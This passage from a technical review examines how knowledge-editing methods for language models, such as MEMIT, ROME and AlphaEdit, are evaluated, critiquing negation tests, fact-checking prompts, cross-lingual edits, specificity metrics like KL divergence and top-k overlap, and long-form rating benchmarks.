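In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the two models in the editing study, whether answers to questions contained false information. Its accuracy fell from 76.5% on the original answers to 55.25% on negated versions, where guessing would give about 50%.

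For a rough comparison with the edited model, we can divide MEMIT's score on negated prompts by its score on plain ones. The result is the share of new answers that survived the addition of "not":

| Dataset | Share of new answers that survived "not" |
|---|---|
| CounterFact | 71% |
| zsRE | 91% |
| MQuAKE | 62% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 8% |

CounterFact and MQuAKE fall inside the range for unedited models, though CounterFact only just does. zsRE is clearly above the range and Wiki-Counterfact is clearly below it. The comparison is loose because the two studies used mostly different models and different prompts, with questions in one and mainly unfinished sentences in the other. But it shows that ordinary trouble with negation could explain much of the result on two of the four datasets.

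A proper control would use facts that the model knew before the edit and calculate

$$\text{excess} = P_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer} \mid \text{negated prompt}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{old answer} \mid \text{negated prompt})$$

where each P is the share of negated prompts that the model completes with that answer. If the unedited Llama-3-8B repeated the old answer on 60% of CounterFact's negated prompts (an invented number), MEMIT's excess would be about 9 points, and the edits would behave much like ordinary facts. If it did so on 5%, the excess would be about 64 points.

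The probability comparison needs its own control. Before the edit, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" was true, so an unedited model that handles negation well should already rate "English" above "French" after "not". Some of the 80.3% on Wiki-Counterfact might therefore predate the edits.

Even a large excess wouldn't establish the cause. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* found that inserted facts can be far more probable than facts the model learnt in training. Adding "not" to a prompt would then have to shift the probabilities much further to change the model's answer. The edit would still be at fault, but for being too strong, and a milder edit might fix the problem.

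### Is the edit a shortcut?

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* proposes a more radical explanation. It compares model editing with adversarial attacks, in which someone adds faint noise to a photograph of a panda so that an image classifier labels it a gibbon. The attacker wants a particular output from the smallest possible change and doesn't care how the network produces it. An editing method has a similar objective, so it may tie "Darrieux" directly to "English" and ignore the words in between. The researchers think this calls the whole approach into question.

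The negation results are consistent with such a shortcut, but they are weak evidence for it because they lack a baseline. The previous section has better evidence. Single MEMIT edits sharply lowered Llama-3-8B's Relation Score in an experiment that included the unedited model for comparison and did not use negation.

The shortcut can't fully explain the results, though. Adding "not" removed 29% of the new answers on CounterFact and 92% on Wiki-Counterfact, so the words after the name matter to some degree. The study tested only locate-then-edit methods. Running fine-tuning or in-context editing on the same prompts would help show whether the weakness is in these editors or in the models, since an in-context edit states the new fact in plain words. The study doesn't seem to have a published reply yet.

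Its more modest conclusion is that benchmarks need prompts on which the new answer is wrong. That conclusion holds without any of this, as the three imaginary editors illustrated.

### Judging the new fact true or false

The second experiment in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* tests for the opposite fault. It combines the target prompt and the new answer into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and instructs the model to act as a strict fact-checker and reply only "true" or "false". After a successful edit, the correct reply is "true". The model can't pass just by producing the new answer, because the prompt already contains it.

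These are the results for MEMIT, in percent.

| Dataset | Llama-3-8B: efficacy | Llama-3-8B: true-or-false accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: efficacy | Qwen2.5-7B: true-or-false accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 64.6 | 93.4 | 37.3 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 64.4 | 96.5 | 48.8 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 32.8 | 69.9 | 14.9 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 60.9 | 58.0 | 13.6 |

On CounterFact, the edited Qwen2.5-7B completed 93.4% of the target prompts with the new answer but accepted only 37.3% of the matching statements as true. Llama-3-8B did considerably better with the same editor and dataset. Its edits may have spread further, or it may just be more inclined to reply "true".

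The researchers consider the two tasks about equally difficult, but they give no figures for facts that the models learnt in training, such as how often the unedited Qwen2.5-7B accepts "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French". If a "strict" fact-checker rejects half of such statements, 37.3% is less alarming than it looks. The instruction also comes before the name and slightly alters the key there, so an edit made on a bare unfinished sentence may be weaker.

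The researchers did record the unedited models' replies to the edited statements, but used them only to choose which cases to score. They dropped statements to which the unedited model hadn't replied "true" or "false", and those that the model called true both before and after the edit. The second rule lowers the accuracy. In an invented example, the unedited model calls 20 of 100 statements true. After the edits, it calls 18 of those 20 true, along with 50 of the other 80. It has accepted 68% of the statements, but with the 18 left out, the accuracy is 50 out of 82, or 61%. The rule makes sense, because if the model accepted a statement all along, its replies can't show whether the edit worked. But dropping all 20 would have been fairer, because the two that went from true to false now count as failures.

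A larger weakness is that "true" is the only right reply in the test, so a model that always replied "true" would score very well. On MQuAKE with Qwen2.5-7B, eight of the nine editors had accuracies between 11.9% and 16.8%. The ninth, EMMET, reached 74.1%, although only 38.2% of its edits had succeeded on the target prompt. Since most of the edits had failed, the model probably didn't recognise the new facts, and the edits more likely damaged it in a way that favoured the word "true". The researchers criticise other benchmarks for lacking negative examples, but this test lacks them too. Adding statements of the old facts, for which the right reply is now "false", would fix that.

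### Contexts that bring back the old answer

An edit may also fail when other text comes before the target prompt. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the bare prompt but returns to the old one when certain text precedes the prompt. In their example, ROME edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president of the United States. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but it answered Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first.

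They tried three kinds of added text: the Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question like the one about Biden. For the Darrieux edit, the summary would be about the French language, and the question would be whether her mother tongue is French. The table shows how often, in percent, the old answer came back on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with edits from CounterFact.

| Editor | After a Wikipedia summary | After repetition | After a question |
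|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

The effect occurred with every editor in the table, including AlphaEdit, which had an efficacy of 100% on these same edits. Perfect efficacy therefore doesn't rule out the effect. Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which the effect had already appeared, so the percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary edit would fail in this way.

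It's less clear what brings the old answer back. Xie and colleagues found that the added text weakened the new answer at the end of the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and that certain attention heads in later layers carried the old answer to the end of the prompt. Switching off the most prominent of these heads in ROME-edited models lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6%, so the heads cause part of the effect. They conclude that the heads contain the original knowledge.

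The heads may simply be copying the old answer from the text, since all three kinds of text contain that answer or are about it. The CounterFact+ results showed that unedited models do this too. The main results don't include a comparison with facts that the model learnt in training. One could put a summary of the German language before a question about a French speaker and count how often an unedited model answers "German". If the model rarely did, edited facts would clearly be more fragile than ordinary ones.

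Other evidence does suggest that old facts survive an edit. Holmov and colleagues' mask restored the old answer for most ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, even though the prompt didn't mention that answer. Both explanations could be true if the old fact survives and the added text makes it easier to retrieve.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* includes a related test that challenges the model's new answer. The milder prompt contains the new answer, followed by an objection that it can't be right and a request to think again. The stronger prompt adds the old fact and a made-up reply in which the model agrees and apologises. This resembles a user arguing with an edited model because they remember the old fact. But a model that abandons the new answer might do the same with any fact when challenged, edited or not, so this test needs the same kind of baseline.

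### Edits that stay in one language

Translation is about the purest form of paraphrase, since it changes all the words and keeps the meaning. For *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) wrote 1,010 false edits in Chinese with the help of the language model DeepSeek-R1, matched each with an English version and checked them by hand. One edit changes the main economic form of medieval Europe from the manorial economy to industrial manufacturing. Earlier bilingual sets were mostly translated from English, so they included too few of the people and topics that matter in Chinese.

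Hu and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in Chinese, English or both, then tested it on the target prompts in both languages. The scores are percentages of matching tokens.

| Editor | Language of the edits | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Chinese | 63.2 | 19.6 |
| MEMIT | English | 44.4 | 75.5 |
| MEMIT | Both | 63.2 | 72.7 |
| PMET | Chinese | 41.8 | 19.5 |
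| PMET | English | 43.2 | 19.6 |
| PMET | Both | 43.2 | 19.9 |

MEMIT's edits probably carried over very little between English and Chinese. After English edits, MEMIT scored 44.4% in Chinese, but the unedited model might have scored nearly as high. Hu and colleagues don't report the unedited model's scores, but PMET's scores give an estimate. PMET scored about 42% to 43% in Chinese and 20% in English whatever the language of the edits, so its edits probably had next to no effect, and a model can presumably match that many tokens without any edit. If so, MEMIT's English edits added a point or two in Chinese, and its Chinese edits added nothing in English. The number of edits also made little difference, which supports this reading. With 10, 100 and 1,000 MEMIT edits, the score in the other language stayed between 42.9% and 44.4% in Chinese and between 18.8% and 21.0% in English.

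The edits' weight changes are consistent with this. In one layer of Llama-3-8B, the changes that MEMIT made for the Chinese and the English versions had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to 0.04, and editing in both languages produced almost exactly the sum of the two. One would expect this from an editor that takes its key from the subject's name, because a name in Chinese characters has different tokens and probably a different key. The new answer is also a different word. However, two large sets of weight changes can easily be nearly at right angles by chance, so a comparison with two unrelated batches of English edits would help.

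The AlphaEdit results are less orderly. After 1,000 Chinese edits with this method, Llama-3-8B scored 1.9% in Chinese, far below what the unedited model would presumably score. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* had found the method stable up to 3,000 edits, so the low score seems likely to come from a problem with the settings or with Chinese text. This makes the MEMIT results a safer basis for conclusions.

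An edit can also fail to carry over to another language while changing answers to unrelated questions. Hu and colleagues measured how well edited models preserved those unrelated answers. After 1,000 Chinese MEMIT edits, this score was 92.1% in English but only 65.2% in Chinese. The edits had changed many Chinese answers they should have left alone, yet they did not carry over to the English versions of the edited facts. With just 10 edits, the Chinese score was still 90.2%, so the unwanted changes built up as edits accumulated, but even these few edits failed to carry over to English.

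## Can a good neighbourhood score itself hide spillover?

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts miss some spillover because they never mention the edited subject. The Neighborhood Score can also miss large changes on those prompts, because it only compares the probabilities of the old and new answers.

### Two changes that the score misses

Suppose an edit makes a model give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, and the test uses the prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows invented probabilities for the next word before the edit and in two cases after it. The KL divergences again use natural logarithms.

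| | French | English | German | All other words | Result | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | pass | – |
| After, case 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.12 | pass | 0.33 |
| After, case 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | pass | 0.58 |

In Case 1, as in the earlier Montesquieu example, English gains a lot of probability but French stays ahead, so the prompt passes. However, if the model samples its next word from these probabilities, it will now answer "English" 40% of the time, up from 5%.

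In case 2, the most probable answer is German, which is wrong. The prompt passes anyway because the score compares French only with English. It passes by a wider margin than in case 1, since French is three times as probable as English.

The score can also exaggerate a change. If French had a probability of 0.31 and English 0.30, and the edit swapped them, the prompt would go from pass to fail even though the KL divergence would be only about 0.0003.

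Other pass-or-fail scores have a similar problem. *CounterMoral* (2026) edited models' moral judgements, for example so that neglecting one's duties shows autonomy instead of irresponsibility. The study first counted how often the model gave the same answer as before on ten neighbourhood prompts per edit. This score was identical in every comparison, so the study switched to the absolute difference in token probabilities. Identical scores could also mean that the edits really changed none of these answers, but a count of unchanged answers can't distinguish that from case 1.

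### Three objections to fixed reference answers

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues published a broader criticism, making three objections to specificity scores that use a fixed reference answer. These scores include accuracy on zsRE's control questions and the Neighborhood Score, which is called pairwise accuracy below because it compares two answers.

**The reference answer may not be the model's own answer.** The model may never have known the fact, or it may word the answer differently, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Liu and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions before any edit, and a second model, gpt-5-nano, judged whether each reply agreed with the dataset's answer. Only about 33% did, and just 0.5% of those matched the reference word for word. An exact-match score on zsRE therefore starts near zero and can hardly fall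 after an edit. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) likewise criticises exact matching for rejecting synonyms and differences in formatting.

On CounterFact, 51% of the replies agreed with the dataset, but not all of the other 49% were due to the model lacking the fact. On these prompts, the unedited model preferred the correct answer to the edit's new one 81.2% of the time, well above the 50% we might expect from guessing. CounterFact's prompts are unfinished sentences, so some replies probably continued the sentence in another direction.

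One remedy is to keep the reference answers but count damage only where the model was right before the edit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* does this with its Negative Ripple Rate. Of all the facts the model should have preserved, this is the share it got right before the edit and wrong after it. On RippleEdits with GPT-J, the rate was 65.85% for MEMIT and 71.19% for AlphaEdit. This approach is harder on zsRE, where a similar filter in *SUIT* left only 144 records.

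**Some of the score comes from the wording of the answer.** A model can predict "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts" without knowing anything about the person in the question. This affects tests that feed the model parts of the correct answer.

**The scores reduce gradual changes in behaviour to pass or fail.** Exact matching counts even harmless rewording as an error, while pairwise accuracy is lenient enough to pass both Montesquieu cases.

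### Teacher forcing

When a model generates an answer on its own, it predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already generated. In teacher forcing, the test supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, even if the model would have generated different ones.

Liu and colleagues use the example of Mike, who works at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Suppose an edit about someone else makes the model say Mike works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model gets the first word wrong, but the test then supplies "Illinois", and the model correctly continues with "Institute", "of" and "Technology". If each word is one token, the model scores 75% although its answer is wrong.

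The zsRE results suggest that this matters in practice. The unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a teacher-forced accuracy of 40.6% on questions it had answered correctly and 37.6% on the rest. A measure of preserved knowledge should show a much larger gap than three points between these groups.

Pairwise accuracy can have the same problem when answers are several tokens long. *FisherEdit* (2026), from October, still uses this test, and it scores each answer by its average negative log-probability per token:

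$$\ell(a \mid q) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

The answer with the lower value counts as more likely. Suppose the edit's new answer for Mike's employer is "Harvard", with probability 0.20. His real employer's name starts with "Illinois", which has a probability of only 0.01, and each later word has 0.99. The average is 1.61 for Harvard and 1.16 for the longer name, so the prompt passes, even though the model is about 20 times more likely to write "Harvard". Multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging their logarithms would avoid this. Liu and colleagues describe the test both ways. The choice makes no difference for single-token answers, which "French" and "English" usually are.

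Teacher forcing inflates efficacy too. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested single edits to Llama-3-8B with and without teacher forcing, keeping the rest of the test the same. Without it, efficacy fell from 98.5% to 96.7% for ROME and from 90.8% to 76.5% for WISE, an editor that stores edits in an added memory module. When a task instruction came before the question, efficacy fell from 93.0% to 85.1% for ROME and from 83.8% to 59.2% for WISE. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore uses scores from the model's own output as its core measure.

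The gap can be much larger for specificity. After 1,000 successive WISE edits to Llama-3-8B, Yang and colleagues measured a locality of 0.743 with the usual test and 0.104 with a more realistic one. But the realistic test also changed the prompts, answer length and scoring, so we can't tell how much of this gap comes from teacher forcing.

### Comparing the edited model with the original

Liu and colleagues propose to drop the reference answer and compare the model's response before and after the edit. One of their measures is KL divergence at the last token of the question, which Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had already used with CounterFact+. The other is top-k overlap, the share of the k most probable next tokens that stay the same:

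$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|S_k^{\text{before}} \cap S_k^{\text{after}}|}{k}$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of the k most probable tokens. If two of the top five tokens drop out, the top-5 overlap is 60%. Top-1 overlap, averaged over many prompts, is the share of prompts on which the most probable token hasn't changed.

Neither measure needs a correct answer, so both also work on questions the model gets wrong. But top-k overlap can also miss spillover. Top-1 overlap detects case 2, where German takes first place, but misses case 1, where French keeps it. With larger values of k, the overlap ignores order within the set. If French and English were both among the top five and swapped places, the top-5 overlap could still be 100%, although the Neighborhood Score would record a failure.

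KL divergence detects both cases, but a single number doesn't show where the probability went. At the answer to an edited prompt, *KLOD* removes the correct answer token from both distributions, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and then calculates the KL divergence. *KLOD* doesn't apply this to neighbourhood prompts, but it would be informative there. Removing "English" from the Montesquieu example leaves a divergence of about 0.0005 in case 1 and 0.6 in case 2, so the first edit did almost nothing except make English more probable, while the second changed the probabilities of the other answers relative to one another.

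*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) checks for the new answer more directly by counting how often edited answers appear among the most probable tokens on prompts outside the edit scope. This count should be compared with the unedited model's, because "English" may well be among the 20 most probable tokens after a question about anyone's native language even before the edit.

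### Weakening MEMIT's protection on purpose

Liu and colleagues compared the measures by varying λ, the weight MEMIT gives to protecting old outputs. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a single batch at each of five values of λ. Pairwise accuracy and top-1 overlap are percentages.

| λ | Pairwise accuracy | Top-1 overlap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 100 | 0 |
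| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 0.015 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 0.127 |
| 15,000 (usual setting) | 87.7 | 76.8 | 0.431 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 74.3 | 0.539 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 0.552 |

As λ fell from its highest to its lowest value, pairwise accuracy dropped by 2.6 points and top-1 overlap by 21.3. At the usual setting, 2,000 edits had changed the most probable next token on almost a quarter of the prompts, yet pairwise accuracy was only 1.6 points below the unedited model's. Someone who saw only that score would reasonably conclude that the edits had done almost no damage.

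### MEMIT, AlphaEdit and WISE

Liu and colleagues then compared ten editors on the same model and dataset. These are some of the results, in percent except for the last column.

| Editor | Efficacy | Pairwise accuracy | Top-1 overlap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 7.6 | 89.3 | 100 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 0.43 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 71.2 | 0.63 |
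| PMET | 99.2 | 83.9 | 61.2 | 1.15 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 97.7 | 0.09 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit differ by half a point in pairwise accuracy, but AlphaEdit changed the most probable token on 5.6% more of the prompts. On zsRE, which editor is better depends on the kind of measure. AlphaEdit has higher teacher-forced accuracy (45.3% against 43.3%) but much lower top-1 overlap (32.6% against 46.0%).

*Revisiting Ripple Effects* found nearly the same values on Llama-3-8B, with a CounterFact top-1 overlap of 77.4% for MEMIT and 71.4% for AlphaEdit. The close match is surprising because that test sampled only 200 edit requests per dataset. If it made only 200 edits, we would expect less damage than from 2,000 edits.

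The comparison doesn't show that AlphaEdit is worse in general. Fang and colleagues applied their 2,000 edits in successive batches and found the opposite order, so AlphaEdit's advantage may only appear when edits accumulate. Liu and colleagues used one large batch because successive edits also change the keys that MEMIT is meant to protect, which makes the effect of λ harder to isolate.

WISE has by far the highest overlap, but this means little, because its efficacy was only 18.0% and the unedited model already scored 7.6%. An editor that did nothing would have an overlap of 100%. Overlap is therefore useful only for comparing editors that install a similar share of their edits. Liu and colleagues don't report efficacy at each setting in the λ experiment, so with λ at 1,500,000, the other answers may have stayed the same partly because the edits were too weak to work.

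The WISE row also shows a change that top-1 overlap misses. Pairwise accuracy fell by 5.9 points, although the most probable token changed on only 2.3% of the prompts. This can happen when neither answer is the most probable next token. If "a" ranks first, for example, "English" can overtake "French" lower in the ranking without changing the top-1 overlap. With longer answers, the change may also come after the first token.

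### Is more movement the same as more harm?

Liu and colleagues judge the measures by how closely each one follows the regulariser, the part of MEMIT's objective that penalises changes to old outputs. They use Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It is the number of pairs of models that two measures put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1, when the two orderings are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other.

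Top-k overlap and KL divergence both reached 1.00 on CounterFact. But pairwise accuracy also reached 0.87, which hardly supports the paper's conclusion that reference-based scores correlate only weakly with the regulariser. The six models in the λ table form 15 pairs, and pairwise accuracy puts 14 of them in the right order:

$$\tau = \frac{14 - 1}{15} \approx 0.87$$

Pairwise accuracy ranks the five edited models in the correct order. Its only error is that the unedited model scores 0.4 points below the model with the strongest protection.

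It was also more responsive on the other two models Liu and colleagues tested. The arrows show the change from the strongest protection to the weakest.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Top-1 overlap | τ for pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 89.7 → 87.1 | 95.4 → 74.1 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 XL | 77.8 → 68.4 | 95.6 → 57.9 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.5 → 68.5 | 92.4 → 53.8 | 1.00 |

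The pairwise score dropped by 17 points on Qwen2.5-7B, which is easy to notice. The finding that the score stays nearly flat therefore applies mainly to Llama-3-8B, and even there the score put the settings in the right order.

The case against accuracy on zsRE is stronger than the paper's figures suggest. Liu and colleagues report correlations of 0.73 for exact matching and 0.60 for teacher-forced accuracy but omit the signs. Both are negative when recalculated from the published scores, because accuracy mostly rose as the protection weakened. The unedited model, which by definition has no spillover, ranks last on both measures.

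Liu and colleagues also argue that a good measure should rank editors similarly on different datasets. For Llama-3-8B, the rank correlation (τ) between CounterFact and zsRE was 0.97 with top-1 overlap and −0.09 with the reference-based alternative. Some disagreement is unsurprising with the alternative, because it uses pairwise accuracy on CounterFact and teacher-forced accuracy on zsRE. For GPT-2 XL, the correlation with top-1 overlap was only 0.47.

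More fundamentally, the regulariser isn't an independent measure of harm. It measures how much the edited layers' outputs change, and KL divergence measures how much the model's final predictions change, so we would expect the two to agree whether or not the model lost any facts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the regulariser's strength doesn't fully determine specificity.

The next token can also change when the fact does not. Before an edit, a model might complete the Montesquieu prompt with "the French language", and afterwards with "French". The top-1 overlap for this prompt would be zero, even though the answer is the same. This probably explains part of the large change on zsRE, where the usual λ gave a top-1 overlap of only 43.6%. Exact matches rose from 0.2% to 5.2%, probably because the edits made the model more likely to start with the answer, as UltraEdit's edits seem to have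 done.

Both measures can also miss a changed fact. "University of Michigan" and "University of Oxford" begin with the same words, so an edit could replace one with the other without changing the first token.

A better validation would have the model write full answers before and after the edit, both for prompts whose top token changed and for prompts whose top token didn't, and ask people which answers now state a different fact. This would show how much factual damage to expect at a given overlap or KL divergence. Until someone does this, a high KL divergence is good evidence that the edit changed the model's behaviour on a prompt, but weaker evidence that it damaged the model's factual knowledge.

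### Testing points between written prompts

All these measures still depend on which prompts a dataset contains. EVK-Bench, the test set in *Beyond Local Edits*, tries to avoid this limit. A language model first turns each token into a vector called an embedding. EVK-Bench changes these vectors directly, in three steps:

1. It takes 2,000 CounterFact prompts and converts them into embeddings.
2. It adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. With one version of each kind, this gives 6,000 inputs.
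3. It feeds the same noisy input to the unedited and the edited model and compares their hidden states at the last token.

The Embedding Stability score is the cosine similarity of the two hidden states, multiplied by 100. A second score, Text Stability, is based on the same comparison for 5,000 written prompts that relate to the edited facts but have no single right answer. These are the results for Llama-3-8B.

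| Editor | CounterFact specificity | Embedding Stability | Text Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 90.0 | 100 | 100 |
| ROME | 45.2 | 52.1 | 50.6 |
| PRUNE | 56.2 | 74.1 | 64.6 |
| MEMIT | 70.1 | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| RECT | 70.7 | 83.8 | 72.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 77.2 | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| EVK-Edit | 80.0 | 84.4 | 74.7 |

It's hard to say what an Embedding Stability of 83.7 means for someone using the model. The paper acknowledges that the noisy inputs need not correspond to any text, so there may be no question a user could type that produces them. Its plots show that the inputs occupy different regions from CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. The paper interprets this as broader coverage, but the test could also be covering regions where no real prompt falls. The amount of noise is the same for all three models tested, although it may be mild for one model's embeddings and overwhelming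 for another's.

EVK-Bench can also penalise an edit for generalising. All its noisy inputs start from the target prompt, and with little noise they remain close to it. If a noisy version of "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" still works like the original prompt, it falls within the edit's scope and the model should respond differently after the edit, but EVK-Bench counts this change as instability.

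The new scores add little to CounterFact specificity for comparing editors. Text Stability ranks the six editors in the same order as CounterFact specificity on all three models. Embedding Stability gives that order too on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and on Llama-3-8B it differs only in where it places AlphaEdit. This agreement is some reassurance that the scores reflect real spillover, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that EVK-Bench reveals effects the conventional scores miss.

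The best evidence that the noisy inputs relate to actual prompts comes from EVK-Edit, the paper's own editor, which adds to AlphaEdit a penalty for changing the model's predictions on noisy versions of the target prompt. That penalty makes a good EVK-Bench score unsurprising, but EVK-Edit also scored 1.9 to 2.8 points higher than AlphaEdit on CounterFact specificity, depending on the model. Its paraphrase scores were 1.1 to 1.5 points lower, as one would expect if some of the noisy inputs belonged inside the edit scope.

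## Do short-answer tests predict what an edited model writes?

Most editing tests check one word, or a few tokens, after a short prompt. When Meng and colleagues used KE to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the edited model also placed Robert Millikan in medicine. A short-answer test would have detected that change, but not the medical school that the model added later in the text.

Longer text also showed that an edit can work in one sentence and fail in another. The KE-edited model wrote that Curie had published books on medicine, but when the prompt introduced him as someone's favourite scientist, it wrote that he discovered polonium. The ROME-edited model was more consistent and wrote that he invented the first vaccine. It's unclear whether the vaccine claim counts as spillover. The edit didn't mention vaccines, but the model has to make up some achievement for a Curie who worked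 in medicine.

Meng and colleagues scored generated text in two ways. Their consistency score measures how similar the text's vocabulary is to that of texts about subjects for which the new answer is true, and their fluency score falls when the text repeats itself. Neither score measures whether other facts in the text have changed.

Short-answer test scores can even fail to show that a model no longer works. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared such scores with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, after single edits to GPT-2 XL. The tests included PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense on which guessing gives about 50%.

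| Edit | Locality | Consistency | Fluency | Perplexity | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the software Motion: Apple → Microsoft | 1 | 69.1 | 612 | 6,275 | 54.6% |
| Headquarters of Vanderbilt University: Nashville → Toronto | 0 | 43.7 | 643 | 68 | 70.8% |

The first edit ruined the model, yet it got a perfect locality score and the higher consistency score. The second edit failed on locality but left the model far more usable. These cases were hand-picked. Later work by the same group also replaced ROME with a corrected version because the original computed its keys inconsistently, so single edits may now cause such collapses less often.

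### Rating whole passages

In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) built LEME, a test for paragraph-length text. For each edit, they searched Wikidata for entities linked to both the subject and the old answer, and chose the one with the most links. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, this entity is the Champ de Mars, the park beside the tower.

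The edited model then writes one article about the tower and another about the park. Each prompt lists properties to cover, such as the city, the country and the architect, without giving their values. The dataset has 3,867 of these prompt pairs based on CounterFact and 3,522 based on zsRE.

Raters score each article from 1 to 7 on several statements. The statement closest to specificity, called factual consistency, is "ignoring the new fact, most of the old facts are still true". The problem of edit scope arises again here, because in the instructions to raters, an article that puts the Champ de Mars in Rome is a good example of consistency with the edit and a bad example of consistency with the old facts. An editor that moves the park along with the Eiffel Tower therefore scores higher on the first scale and lower on the second.

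Eight computer science students rated passages for 12 edits, and four more replaced raters whose answers were poor or agreed very little with the others. Agreement was still weak. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was about 0.34 overall and 0.21 for factual consistency. It was −0.02 for whether a passage contradicted itself.

To rate more passages, Rosati and colleagues trained a smaller language model, mostly on ratings by GPT-4. Its agreement with the students was 0.62 overall and 0.45 for factual consistency. That is higher than the students' agreement with one another, perhaps partly because the model was also trained on some of their ratings. A version trained without the students' ratings reached 0.45 overall.

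The table shows its average ratings for Llama-2-7b-chat after 100 separate CounterFact edits.

| Editor | New fact appears in the subject's article | Old facts kept, subject's article | Old facts kept, related article |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 1.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| In-context editing | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| MEND | 1.6 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 5.9 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| ROME | 5.6 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
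| MEMIT | 5.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT cause much more "factual drift" than other methods, but constrained fine-tuning did just as badly on these edits. The researchers found no significant correlation between the two ratings. In this table, however, only the three editors that lost old facts made edits that took hold, and the other two hardly installed the new facts.

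For a second measure, annotators judged whether a passage supported, contradicted or left open a particular statement, such as the year the tower was completed. They agreed much better than on the 7-point scale (α of about 0.65), and a model trained on their labels was right 85% of the time. The model's labels showed that passages contradicted more of the old facts after ROME and MEMIT edits than before any edit, so the drift isn't just an artefact of vague ratings.

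### Did specificity predict the long-form results?

Rosati and colleagues found that short-answer tests did not predict the ratings of passages written by edited models. They ran the usual short tests on the same edits and calculated rank correlations with the passage ratings. For factual and internal consistency, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.05. The rating for whether the new fact appeared in the text had a correlation of only 0.10 with short-form edit success.

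Noisy ratings weaken any correlation, but probably not by this much. If we treat 0.45 as the reliability of the factual-consistency ratings, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.5 × √0.45, or 0.34.

The length of the text may not be the main reason either. LEME covers the edited subject's other properties and one closely related entity, while the usual specificity tests cover neighbours or unrelated subjects. Earlier experiments with short prompts found heavy damage to other facts about the edited subject that the Neighborhood Score missed. To isolate the effect of length, one could test the properties LEME lists with short questions and compare the answers with the articles.

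Some failures do need a longer text to appear. Rosati and colleagues read 200 of the lowest-rated outputs, which are examples of what can go wrong and don't show how often it does:

- After an edit moved the birthplace of the French writer Paul Guimard to Russia, the model wrote about a Russian cosplayer of that name born in the 1980s. The related article still described the original Guimard.
- An edited model named Nintendo as the creator of the iPod and, in the next sentence, Apple.
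- An edit to the actress Jeanne Moreau's birthplace made her Polish, and the article about her teacher Denis d'Inès made him Polish too.

The first edit would pass a short-answer test on Guimard's birthplace. LEME covers only older models and single edits, so the ratings are now mainly of historical interest.

### When the model has to finish its own answer

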